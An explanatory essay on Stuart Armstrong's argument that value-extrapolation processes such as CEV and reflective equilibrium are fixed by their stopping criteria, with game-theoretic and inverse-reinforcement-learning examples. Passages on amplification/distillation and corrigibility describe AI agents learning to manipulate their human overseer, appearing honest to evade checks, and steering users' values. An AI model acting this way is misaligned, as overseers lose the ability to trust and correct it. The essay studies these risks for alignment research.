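# Values determined by stopping properties: Stuart Armstrong on when reflection should halt

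## Why define human values by a process of reflection at all?

An AI system that acts on people's values needs some account of what those values are, and nobody knows how to write one down. One common answer is to define them by a procedure that starts with what a person values now, revises it step by step, and treats whatever the person values at the end as what they "really" value. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed such procedures in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, a short 2018 post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussion of AI safety. He argued that the result of this kind of extrapolation depends more on its stopping criterion, the condition that ends the process, than on the values it began with.

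Before asking where a process of reflection should stop, we can ask why anyone would start one instead of taking people's values as they are today.

### Four defects of present values

Armstrong argues briefly in the post that "current human values" is too imprecise to serve as a goal, because nobody has thought hard about every situation and experience changes what people value. He expanded on this a year later in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describing human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined.

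Contradiction is the most familiar of these. For example, someone may want to be thin and also want a slice of cake. Many people think one of these wishes should take priority, usually the long-term one. This is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Meta-preferences don't reliably settle the matter, because they conflict as well. Armstrong adds that this is true even of philosophers' meta-preferences.

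Values also change. A student who is sure at twenty that she never wants children may have two at thirty-five and value little else. She may have had no facts wrong at either age, so it is hard to say which of her values an AI should have followed. Other people can also change someone's values on purpose, as advertisers do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a machine learning system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from the sales that they really like the product.

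Armstrong thinks the other defects are fairly easy to deal with compared with the last, which is that people's values leave many situations undecided. Suppose voters elect a leader who then starts to govern like an autocrat. People who believe in both resisting tyranny and respecting elections may not have a preference yet, because the case involves both. They will form one, and which one may depend on the order in which they hear the news. A powerful AI could produce much stranger cases. Armstrong's example is a race of people bred to strongly want slavery without enjoying it. Most people's objections to slavery rely on the fact that slaves do not want to be slaves, so in this case those objections start to conflict with one another.

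Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar view from research on human choice. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI with someone's preferences when those preferences change or vary by context.

### Why watching people does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's values from what they do rather than from what they think about themselves. The AI watches someone act and looks for a reward function, a number for each action in each situation, that would explain the behaviour. Because people make systematic mistakes, the AI also has to guess how well they pursue what they want.

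They write R for the reward function and p for the planner, which stands for all the skill, bias and muddle that turns a reward function into behaviour. The behaviour itself is a policy, π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. So

p(R) = π,

and an observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann are generous to the observer here: they grant perfect knowledge of the policy, which means that nothing remains to learn by watching. Even so, for any policy and any reward function whatever, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

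A small case shows how bad this is. Whenever a waiter offers Anna cake or fruit, she takes the cake. At least three accounts of her fit:

| Account of Anna | Value to her of cake | Value to her of fruit | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most | More cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least | No cake |
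| No goals at all | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "take the cake" | Nothing |

All three predict the same behaviour at every future meal, so observing more meals cannot distinguish them. The same construction works for any policy. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, the person is perfectly rational. Negating both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, because the two signs cancel.

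This ambiguity differs from the ones researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither the person's behaviour nor their ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't matter. Anna's three accounts, however, imply opposite ways of treating her. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the danger using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the value of the best available policy and the value of the one an agent follows. If R is unconstrained, then for any policy an AI follows, there is some reward function under which that policy has at least half of the worst possible regret.

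### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Most of the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann explains why an AI can't get around the theorem by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. This is the obvious reply to the theorem, because scientists usually do the same when many theories fit.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. If a pair (p, R) fits the behaviour π, applying p to R produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the odd accounts of Anna adds only a few lines of code to π, for "reward whatever π does" or "ignore the reward", so its complexity is at or near the minimum.

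The sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as how far irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include a judgement about which parts of the person's behaviour are errors, which people disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

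They argue but do not prove that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which is more or less what everyone is looking for. Not much depends on this, though, because they did prove that flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward changes the complexity very little. Even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, an account on which the person wants the exact opposite would be about as simple.

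One could try to avoid this result in three ways. One can invent a programming language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this; their proofs cover "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations take little code. One can also penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but that doesn't rule out versions of the odd accounts. Or one can require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three accounts of Anna, but it probably allows hybrids that treat her as a rule-follower in some situations and as perfectly rational in others.

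The observer has to add what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, but people clearly have them, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Seeing the reasoning inside her head would help only someone who already knew which parts of it were about the cards and which were about Bob.

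### What later work has changed

Later research has mostly worked out what behaviour reveals once one assumes how a person chooses. The standard assumption is that people choose optimally apart from some well-behaved randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even then behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, because certain adjustments that depend only on the situation leave every choice the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) deals with this by a normalisation, a constraint that selects one reward function from each set that produces the same behaviour.

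Other research aims to recover less than the full reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observations from environments that work differently enough yield a reward function that transfers, even if the full reward remains unknown. The goal in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) is only a reward that approximately preserves how players respond to one another, and the paper still assumes that some players are close to optimal.

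These are real advances, but they narrow down R for a given p, and nobody knows Anna's p. The assumed planner is also often wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour do not match reality in most applications, and analyses how much error the inference can tolerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies if people's biases are learned from data along with their preferences, unless something limits what the biases can be. If anything, the problem has grown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour also fails to determine an agent's model of how the world works.

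*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same record of a person's life, although the person prefers one action in the first world and a different action in the second. Any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record gets. Reliable declarations of preference, experiments, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible can resolve the ambiguity. So asking people may work where watching them does not. But speaking is also behaviour, and calling a declaration reliable assumes something about how a person's words relate to their wishes.

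### The procedures on offer

Defining human values by a process of reflection can be seen as making one large normative assumption. Advocates propose that a person's values are what the person would want after certain changes, and they hope these changes will fill the gaps and remove the contradictions in the person's present values.

**Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV)** is the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. CEV applies this idea to everyone now alive. An AI models their minds in as much detail as it needs and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and were more the people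 they wished to be. This involves much more than correcting factual mistakes. For example, if Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified at the plan.

CEV's stopping point is less clear. The AI acts on the wishes that converge and agree across the extrapolated population, and Yudkowsky describes repeated rounds of judgement that can settle into "a steady state". At one point he suggests extrapolating just far enough for people's wishes to agree, trying a different order of steps if they don't, and giving up if that also fails. He says a system that finds only chaos should shut down safely rather than guess. He also intended CEV as a first procedure that could lead to a vote to replace it, and he declared part of his essay obsolete in the essay itself. A later restatement, Arbital's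 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central idea of doing what existing people would want if they knew what the AI knows and could think as fast, to whatever extent most of them would want the same things.

**Reflective equilibrium** is an older idea, developed without machines in mind. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and applied it to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgements, the ones they make when well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. Rawls's examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. The person then looks for general principles that fit these judgements, and revises one or the other wherever they clash. The process ends when the principles and judgements agree. Rawls adds that this equilibrium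 is "not necessarily stable", since a new case or argument can upset it.

How soon the person may stop depends on the version of reflective equilibrium. The Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Goodman's method matches Rawls's up to a narrow equilibrium, in which principles fit judgements, but that Rawls then requires the person to consider rival theories and the arguments for and against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this wide version as impossibly demanding in its pure form, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. Philosophers also disagree about how much the first judgements should count by the end. Some give them a mild presumption in their favour, and others would let the person abandon them entirely.

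**Question-and-answer schemes** are the most practical kind. They start with a person and a question. The person's thinking and the choice of what to ask next both drive the process, which ends when the person answers, because the answer then counts as the person's values. A familiar example is training AI systems on human comparisons, where people say which of two outputs they prefer and the system infers a reward function from their replies. An extreme example, which Armstrong described to the Future of Life Institute, is to put the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or a virtual copy of him, in a room for 500 years and hope for something aligned at the end.

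These schemes avoid CEV's long speculative chain, but they depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann note that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. If an AI conducts the interview, it may be able to choose the order, the wording and everything else the person hears before replying.

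## How can the stopping rule fix the result?

Over about five years, beginning with CEV, Armstrong came to think that all of these procedures can drift away from the values they start from, including those in which no AI asks anything.

### Seven steps to the end of life

In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), Armstrong explained why he would not trust even his own extrapolated volition. He imagined a series of selves, each of whom revises his values in a way that seems reasonable to him at the time:

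1. Armstrong 1, the present one, wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he values all sentient creatures equally.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to all living things.
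5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 can't say what makes a thing worthwhile, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

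Armstrong rejects one possible defence of Armstrong 7, that his values are the ones Armstrong 1 would reach by a path he wanted to follow. Now that Armstrong knows where the path leads, he wants a different one. He also gives the final values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values at all, and those would have grown out of his own too.

Several readers objected to individual steps in the story. They argued that a boundary can be blurred and still exist, and that the difficulty of classifying viruses is no reason to treat a rock like a dog. One reader added that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and that a more intelligent Armstrong should be quicker to notice this. These criticisms are fair, since CEV is supposed to extrapolate people who think better than they do now. The story is therefore weak evidence about what CEV would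 do.

Correcting the steps in general is harder, as another reader showed with a short dialogue. In it, the reader shows an AI the sequence as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The reader isn't smart enough to answer and asks to be made a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule that identifies the safe upgrades.

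### How much of the starting point survives

In the comments, Armstrong and his readers also discussed how to tell whether the starting values or the process matters more. One suggestion was to count the attractors, the end states that a process reaches from many starting points and then does not leave. If there are few attractors, the process determines more of the outcome than the starting values do. The example given was ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors.

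Identifying one of ten trillion equally likely starting points takes log₂(10¹³) ≈ 43 bits, or the answers to about 43 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Learning which of the thousand attractors the process reached provides at most log₂(10³) ≈ 10 bits. The other 33 bits are lost because, on average, ten billion starting points lead to each attractor.

Ten bits is the maximum, reached only when every attractor draws the same number of starting points. If one attractor draws 99 per cent of them and the other 999 share the rest equally, the result carries less than a fifth of a bit about where the process began. But the calculation treats all differences between starting points alike, and the bits that survive could be the ones people care about most.

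### Errors that end the process early

Armstrong extended the worry to reflective equilibrium in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015). A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when they no longer want to change their moral views or their rules for revising them. As Armstrong puts it, "the morality judges itself". The process starts from the person's first judgements, but the definition of a finished morality does not mention them, so a process that has gone badly wrong can still meet that definition.

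He also argued that any long process of reflection will include some mistakes, whether in computing, concepts or human reasoning. A mistake that leads to an unstable state may get corrected later, but one that leads to a stable state ends the process. Armstrong's example is a person who tries to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, but it becomes much easier if the person drops one of the two values. That value is then unlikely to return, because the conflict that kept the person thinking about it has gone.

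Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose that each of 100 revisions has a 1 per cent chance of removing a particular value, and that nothing ever restores it. The value then survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a person has ten such values and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten survive is about one in 23,000. These rates are invented, and a careful process might do far better. But a person's final values could depend on accidents along the way as well as on the starting values and the process.

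### The argument of 2018

*Values determined by “stopping” properties* turns these worries into a general argument. Write v₀ for a person's present values and v₁, v₂ and so on for the values after each revision. The process stops at the first vₜ that passes some test. The test is a local stopping criterion if passing it depends on vₜ alone, and not on v₀ or on the steps between. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

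1. Present values are too incomplete and changeable to serve as a goal, so we need an extrapolation process.
2. The result of the process is whatever values pass its stopping criterion.
3. In the usual cases, the criterion is local.
4. A process with a local stopping criterion can drift very far from its starting point, even under mild pressure in one direction.
5. So nothing in such a process limits how far the final values can be from the original ones, or how bad they can be.

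Armstrong supports the third premise with four cases.

| Case | What drives the change | Stopping criterion | What the criterion ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus-eaters | The pursuit of pleasure | Nobody wants to leave their drowsy contentment | Whether they would have chosen it beforehand |
| Mindless outsourcers | Competition to be efficient | Nobody is left who could change anything | What these minds valued before they gave up their own thinking |
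| CEV | More knowledge, faster thought and the person's own ideals | The idealised person sees no need to change further | How different that person is from the real one |
| An AI that steers a person's answers | The AI's choice of what the person hears | The person gives an answer | How the AI obtained it |

The lotus-eaters are people who have followed hedonism to its logical conclusion. The mindless outsourcers are uploads (human minds run as software) that destroy their own identities under competitive pressure. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, describes a similar possibility. Artificial minds that compete for wages might outsource more and more of their thinking, and might not be conscious if consciousness doesn't help them earn. That could leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it. Such a world easily passes the test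 that nobody wants to change it.

Both of these are ways a society might drift, and nobody proposes them as methods for finding out what people value. Armstrong counts them as extrapolations because values change in them until something stops the change. CEV is proposed as such a method, but he describes it a little too simply. Yudkowsky's picture of a steady state fits Armstrong's description, but his suggestion of extrapolating just far enough for people's wishes to agree would favour results closer to where people started.

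Armstrong finds the AI case "a bit different in flavour". A person's answer ends the process whether it came from free choice, a trick or a threat. An AI with a goal of its own can therefore work towards an answer that serves that goal, whereas the lotus-eaters' world can arise without anyone aiming at it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because a local criterion need not lose the starting values. Someone who is already content with their values passes the test "no wish to change" at v₀, so the process stops there and preserves all of them. Values drift only if something keeps pushing the person to change them.

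### A race to the bottom, with numbers

Armstrong illustrates premise 4 with a game. Two players each name a number between 0 and 1,000,000, and both begin at 1,000,000. The player with the higher number gets that many euros. The player with the strictly lower number gets that many euros plus two. They take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to. Armstrong says that greedy, short-sighted players will undercut each other by one each time, until one is at 1 and the other at 0.

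With these payoffs, the undercutting stops after one move. The first player gains by dropping to 999,999, which pays 1,000,001. The second player still gets 1,000,000 and would get the same by undercutting to 999,998, so has no reason to do it. If the second player undercut anyway, the first would do better by returning to 1,000,000 than by undercutting again. The ending Armstrong describes fits a slightly different rule, in which both players get the lower number and the player who named it gets two euros more.

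The Traveller's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, works as Armstrong intended. An airline loses two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller separately to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Suppose that the travellers start at 100 and take turns to make the best reply to each other's claim:

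| Move | Who moves | New claim | Other's claim | Mover's payoff before | Mover's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 99 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | B | 98 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | A | 97 | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 98 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 99 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each move benefits the player who makes it. All but the first and last moves gain that player 3 dollars and cost the other 5. After 99 moves, each player has 2 dollars instead of 100. They stop there because neither can gain by changing only their own claim, a test that depends only on the current pair of claims. All 9,801 possible pairs of opening claims lead to the same end, so the opening claims can't be inferred from the result. If the airline raised the maximum claim to a million dollars, the players would still finish at 2.

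Armstrong later published a sound version of his own in *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad*, and noted that it seemed to be a variant of Basu's game. Each player names an amount up to £1,000,000, both get the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one gives the other 2p. He proves that the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, is for both to name £0. The key step is that a player who might name more than £0 can do better by replacing the highest amount they might name with one a penny below the other player's highest. He also gives a game with two options in which the equilibrium payoff is barely better than the worst possible one.

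Armstrong's faulty game is still useful because it has the same stopping criterion as Basu's Traveller's Dilemma but a different result. Both games end when neither player wants to change. Armstrong's payoffs reward undercutting only once, so play stops one euro from where it began, while Basu's reward it almost to the end, so play goes all the way down.

Players also have to respond to the incentive to lower their claims. In experiments that Monica Capra and colleagues published in 1999, claims stayed well above the equilibrium when the bonus and penalty were small and came close to it when they were large. Participants played repeated rounds against changing opponents and learned the other player's claim after each round, so they could have lowered their claims step by step. This gives some reason to doubt that very mild pressure moves real people very far.

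### An assistant that learns to persuade

Armstrong soon applied the argument to a live proposal for building safe AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had suggested starting with a human and a simple AI agent. The human works with many copies of the agent, which makes the team more capable than either alone. This step is amplification. In the next step, distillation, developers train a faster agent to do what the whole team does. The human then works with copies of the new agent, and the cycle repeats:

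A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the human and A[n] is the agent after n rounds. The hope is that each round makes the agent more capable and keeps it aligned, meaning that it still acts in people's interests.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong imagines that H asks several copies of the agent for a plan and stops the search at the first one H likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. These can be good plans, but they can also be plans that mainly appeal to H's weaknesses. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds, the agents would be extremely good at manipulating H, who would by then rely on them to check for manipulation.

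How quickly this could happen depends on how much each round favours manipulative plans. Suppose that one plan in a hundred succeeds by manipulation, and that each round multiplies the odds of such plans by five. After four rounds, they make up about 86 per cent of the total. If each round multiplies the odds by only 1.1, they take 48 rounds to reach about half. Armstrong gives no figure for this advantage, so his "few more levels" is a guess.

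H could try to find corrupted agents and reject them. But this favours agents that look honest, and a corrupt agent may find it easier to look perfectly honest than an honest one does. Armstrong thinks people could easily patch the particular failures he describes. He worries that they would stop patching once nobody could think of another flaw, which is a poor reason to stop. He calls the procedure a random walk through possible minds, guided by "imperfect local criteria", with no reason to expect it to end at a good attractor.

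Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, replied that Armstrong had left out a central part of the proposal. Christiano wants each agent to be corrigible, which means roughly that it tries to help the user and keep the user in control. He does not expect it to have a correct copy of human values. Corrigibility may be easier to learn than values, and small errors in it may do less damage. An agent with slightly wrong values has a reason to manipulate H into accepting them, but an agent that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful probably does not. Wei Dai added that this advantage might not be real.

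Christiano had made the case himself in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible agent knows that it only approximately understands the user's preferences, and that the user would want it to understand them better. When it helps to build a successor, it tries to correct the errors it inherited. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes turn a straying walker back toward the path. If he is right, each step tends to correct earlier errors, and premise 4 does not describe the process well. Errors would shrink over time unless one was large enough to destroy corrigibility itself.

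*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) gives the example of a valet who helps an ageing billionaire choose a charity. The billionaire has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good and wants the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals, health or the billionaire's own community. Each would fit the billionaire's present values well enough, but each would leave him with different values. Forbidding threats and lies doesn't help if a pleasant hour of conversation can lead him anywhere. Armstrong concludes that a powerful AI can't be corrigible in the long run without first working out what the person's values should be, which was the original problem.

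Christiano replied in the comments that intentions matter more than methods. A user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, and object if it is trying to change the user's mind in ways the user doesn't endorse. To hide that aim, the AI would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies, which further questions might expose.

Wei Dai then found a case that this test would miss. Suppose the AI is completely honest but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It offers to explain why the user should value something new, the user asks careful questions, and the AI's truthful answers convince the user of something wrong. Wei Dai asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Nothing would correct the AI after the user's mind had changed if it were corrigible to the original user, but if it were corrigible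 to the current user, it could change the target it is supposed to return to.

Christiano's answer was "Definitely current user". He accepted that the AI, the user or anything else could then shift the user's values, and said the AI should aim to shift them only in ways the user wants. This is a serious reply to the worry about persuasive plans, because a corrigible agent would not be trying to persuade H. But it does not restore a link to the starting values, because an AI that answers to the current user is applying a local criterion, even if it applies it honestly.

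In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai also doubts that an AI could learn corrigibility safely. Christiano's scheme sometimes breaks tasks into small pieces to protect the human from harmful inputs. Wei Dai argues that people can't put into words much of what they know about being helpful, and that they can use this knowledge only when they see a whole task. Breaking tasks into small pieces therefore loses that knowledge, but using larger pieces risks corrupting the person the AI is learning from.

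### Possible drift and likely drift

Armstrong shows that a local stopping criterion places no limit on drift, but he doesn't estimate how likely drift is. In 2013 he said he was not claiming that drift was inevitable, "just that it's possible". Estimating the probability would require knowing how strongly each revision pushes values in one direction, how often errors remove a value permanently, and whether anything like Christiano's ravine counteracts the drift.

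Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about how large these changes would be. Wei Dai feared that small errors in an AI's understanding of how people want their values to change could grow into large ones, especially once AI systems carry most communication between people. Christiano found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had already done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they didn't endorse.

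## Is a distant end point a bad one?

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong treats values drifting far from where they started and values ending up somewhere bad as much the same danger. Several of his readers accepted that the end point might be distant but asked why that would be bad.

### Distance as loss

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, pictured a person's values as a position in a space with a hundred dimensions, of which the person cares deeply about only ten. The position could move any distance along the other ninety without the person losing anything important. Sotala admitted that real values are not independent like this, but he thought his own roughly fit the picture. He values nature, literature, democracy and the human species. If his descendants replaced all of these with something he could not understand, he wouldn't mind, as long as they were happy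 and suffered little.

Armstrong asked in what sense Sotala held these values. Sotala wanted such things for himself and not for everyone, so Armstrong concluded that descendants without them would not be far from Sotala's values. Sotala replied that this depends on how distance is measured. For example, one could measure the share of two people's combined values that they don't have in common. Two people with the same five values are then at distance 0. If one of them acquires 95 trivial values, the distance rises to 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

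Armstrong proposed a measure that ignores trivial differences. Let U and V be utility functions, rules that give each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are preferred. Then

d(U,V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

where E_U(U) is how much U we expect if an agent that maximises U is in charge, and E_V(U) is how much U we expect if an agent that maximises V replaces it. The distance is what U loses by the replacement.

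Suppose that U stands for a person's present values, V for their values after one revision and W for their values after two. There are three possible worlds:

| World | Value by U | Value by V | Value by W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy cities | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Quiet villages | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Pleasant sleep | 0 | 9 | 10 |

A U-maximiser builds cities and a V-maximiser builds villages, so d(U,V) = 10 − 9 = 1, while d(V,U) = 10 − 4 = 6. The measure is therefore not symmetric. The person loses little by revising from U to V, but would then lose a lot by going back.

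Armstrong also mentions that the measure violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This matters more for his argument than he says. A W-maximiser puts everyone to sleep, so d(V,W) = 10 − 9 = 1, but d(U,W) = 10 − 0 = 10. Each revision loses one point by the values the person holds when making it, but the two together lose ten points by the values the person started with. An AI that checked each change only against the user's current values would find two one-point losses and miss the ten-point loss.

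On this measure, a distant result is bad by the standard of the starting values, which answers Sotala. But this answer requires a utility function U, and people want an extrapolation process because they don't have a utility function. Armstrong calls the assumption that there is one false.

The measure also depends on the resources each good requires, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose that U values one unit of human flourishing at 10,000 units of pleasure, while V counts only pleasure. If the resources for one unit of flourishing could produce 1,000 units of pleasure, a U-maximiser chooses flourishing and d(U,V) is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. If they could produce a million units of pleasure, both maximisers choose pleasure and d(U,V) is 0. So values very close to ours could lead to a future with no recognisable human beings, in a universe where human lives require a lot of resources.

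People also disagree about how much being recognisably human matters. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which futures without recognisably human values might seem empty, with the view that a great future must differ radically from humanity today. Sotala's attitude to his descendants is somewhere between the two. Whether a strange future is a disaster or acceptable can therefore depend on whose present values we use to judge it.

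### Fewer end points than starting points

In the comments on *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Armstrong called a process with far fewer attractors than starting points "clearly flawed". The commenter gjm asked why, since most optimisation processes can start almost anywhere and have only a few acceptable places to stop.

Finding a square root is a simple example. To find √2, take any positive guess x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat until x² is close enough to 2. Starting from 1, the guesses run 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. Starting from 100 takes longer but leads to the same number. The stopping criterion is local, and the result doesn't depend on the first guess, which is what we want.

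So gjm is right that losing information about the starting point is not a flaw in itself. The result depends on whether the stopping criterion tests for what we want. The local criterion is harmless for the square root because any positive number that passes the test x² = 2 is the right answer. Passing the test "the person no longer wants to change" gives no such guarantee. In Basu's Traveller's Dilemma, every pair of opening claims also leads to a single end point, 2 dollars each, but both players would rather have almost any other matching pair.

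Another reader suggested that Armstrong's real worry was having several attractors. That need not be a problem either, if the attractors are equally good. But if there are a thousand possible final moralities, each unacceptable by the standards of the others, small accidents along the way may determine which one a person ends up with.

Lukas Gloor, commenting on the same post, denied that people's present selves should have any say in the final result before they have gone through the arguments for it. The seven Armstrongs reminded him of an eighteenth-century white man who rejects rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor agreed that the seven-step story was ridiculous, but he blamed the reasoning at each step, not the conclusion. A further commenter cited theorems in population ethics, the field that compares futures with different numbers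 of people. They prove that every theory in the field violates at least one condition that most people find obvious, so at least there, a conclusion can't be wrong merely because it is shocking.

This is a serious problem for Armstrong, who thinks that people today should be able to find a good end point tolerable, even if parts of it seem odd. Gloor's eighteenth-century man would have kept his prejudices if he had applied that test.

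But past moral progress is weaker evidence for trusting reflection than it seems. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that modern people naturally approve of the process that produced modern values. It also offers explanations of recent moral change that have little to do with better reasoning. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that wanted trade and peace had reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

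Some moral progress also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens can't protest, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain. Even if reflection and protest together corrected many past mistakes, they may not correct mistakes in how we treat chickens or these digital minds.

Gloor's argument shows that we should not judge a distant end point by an unreflective person's horror alone. The approval of the person who reaches it isn't enough either, because the lotus-eaters would also see their history as progress.

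### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone values. They think reflection, like the search for a square root, should end at the right answer wherever it starts. Armstrong says this explains his "intuitive dislike" of some kinds of realism. Whatever counts as finding the moral facts becomes a local stopping criterion, and he wants to know where it leads before he accepts it.

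One commenter replied that the comparison with lotus-eaters was unfair. People object to a future of lotus-eaters because they don't want it, and they would object just as much to one that alternated forever between lotus-eaters and mindless outsourcers. So stability isn't what makes these outcomes bad. Many people do want to reach the moral truth, however far away it is.

Armstrong answered that nobody knows what this truth would be like, and that some realists even expect it to horrify us. He said realists can either show that the end point is good or let him also tie the process to present values. He argued that this added constraint should change little if the end point is good and will help if it isn't.

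The second half of this offer is less generous than it sounds, because a tie to present values changes little only if the truth is close to them. If the truth is far away, as it would have been for Gloor's eighteenth-century man, the tie could prevent people from reaching it. A realist who expects to be horrified by the truth has no reason to accept the offer. Armstrong's demand for a demonstration is better justified, because realists need some way to tell that a process has found moral facts rather than merely stopped.

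He softened his position a year later in *To first order, moral realism and moral anti-realism are the same thing* (2019). He still thought many realist systems amount to a random walk that ends when it meets some formal criterion, but he called this a terrible description of realists themselves. In practice, most realists admit that their method might be wrong, and they would check where it was leading. His example uses a machine imagined by Wei Dai that produces the most convincing argument for any conclusion, tailored to a particular audience. If a realist's method of inquiry included talking to such machines and left people with random new values, the realists Armstrong knows would say the method had failed, even if the new values were perfectly consistent.

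Anti-realists expect to learn. Armstrong, who is one, says that if he studied theories of justice for the first time, he would expect to find sharper categories, simplify his half-formed ideas and meet arguments that changed his values.

The two camps still differ in how far they expect this to go. Realists tend to expect a long process that converges on something with remarkable properties, while anti-realists tend to expect only a few rounds of learning beyond their present morality. When a reader asked what this contrast was based on, Armstrong said it was just his impression from discussions.

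In the 2019 post, Armstrong keeps the 2018 argument against formal procedures but withdraws it as a criticism of most realists. The post also narrows his disagreement with Gloor, because a realist who checks the path for signs of manipulation is no longer using a purely local criterion, and an anti-realist who expects arguments to change their mind is not giving their present values a veto.

### Making today's mistakes permanent

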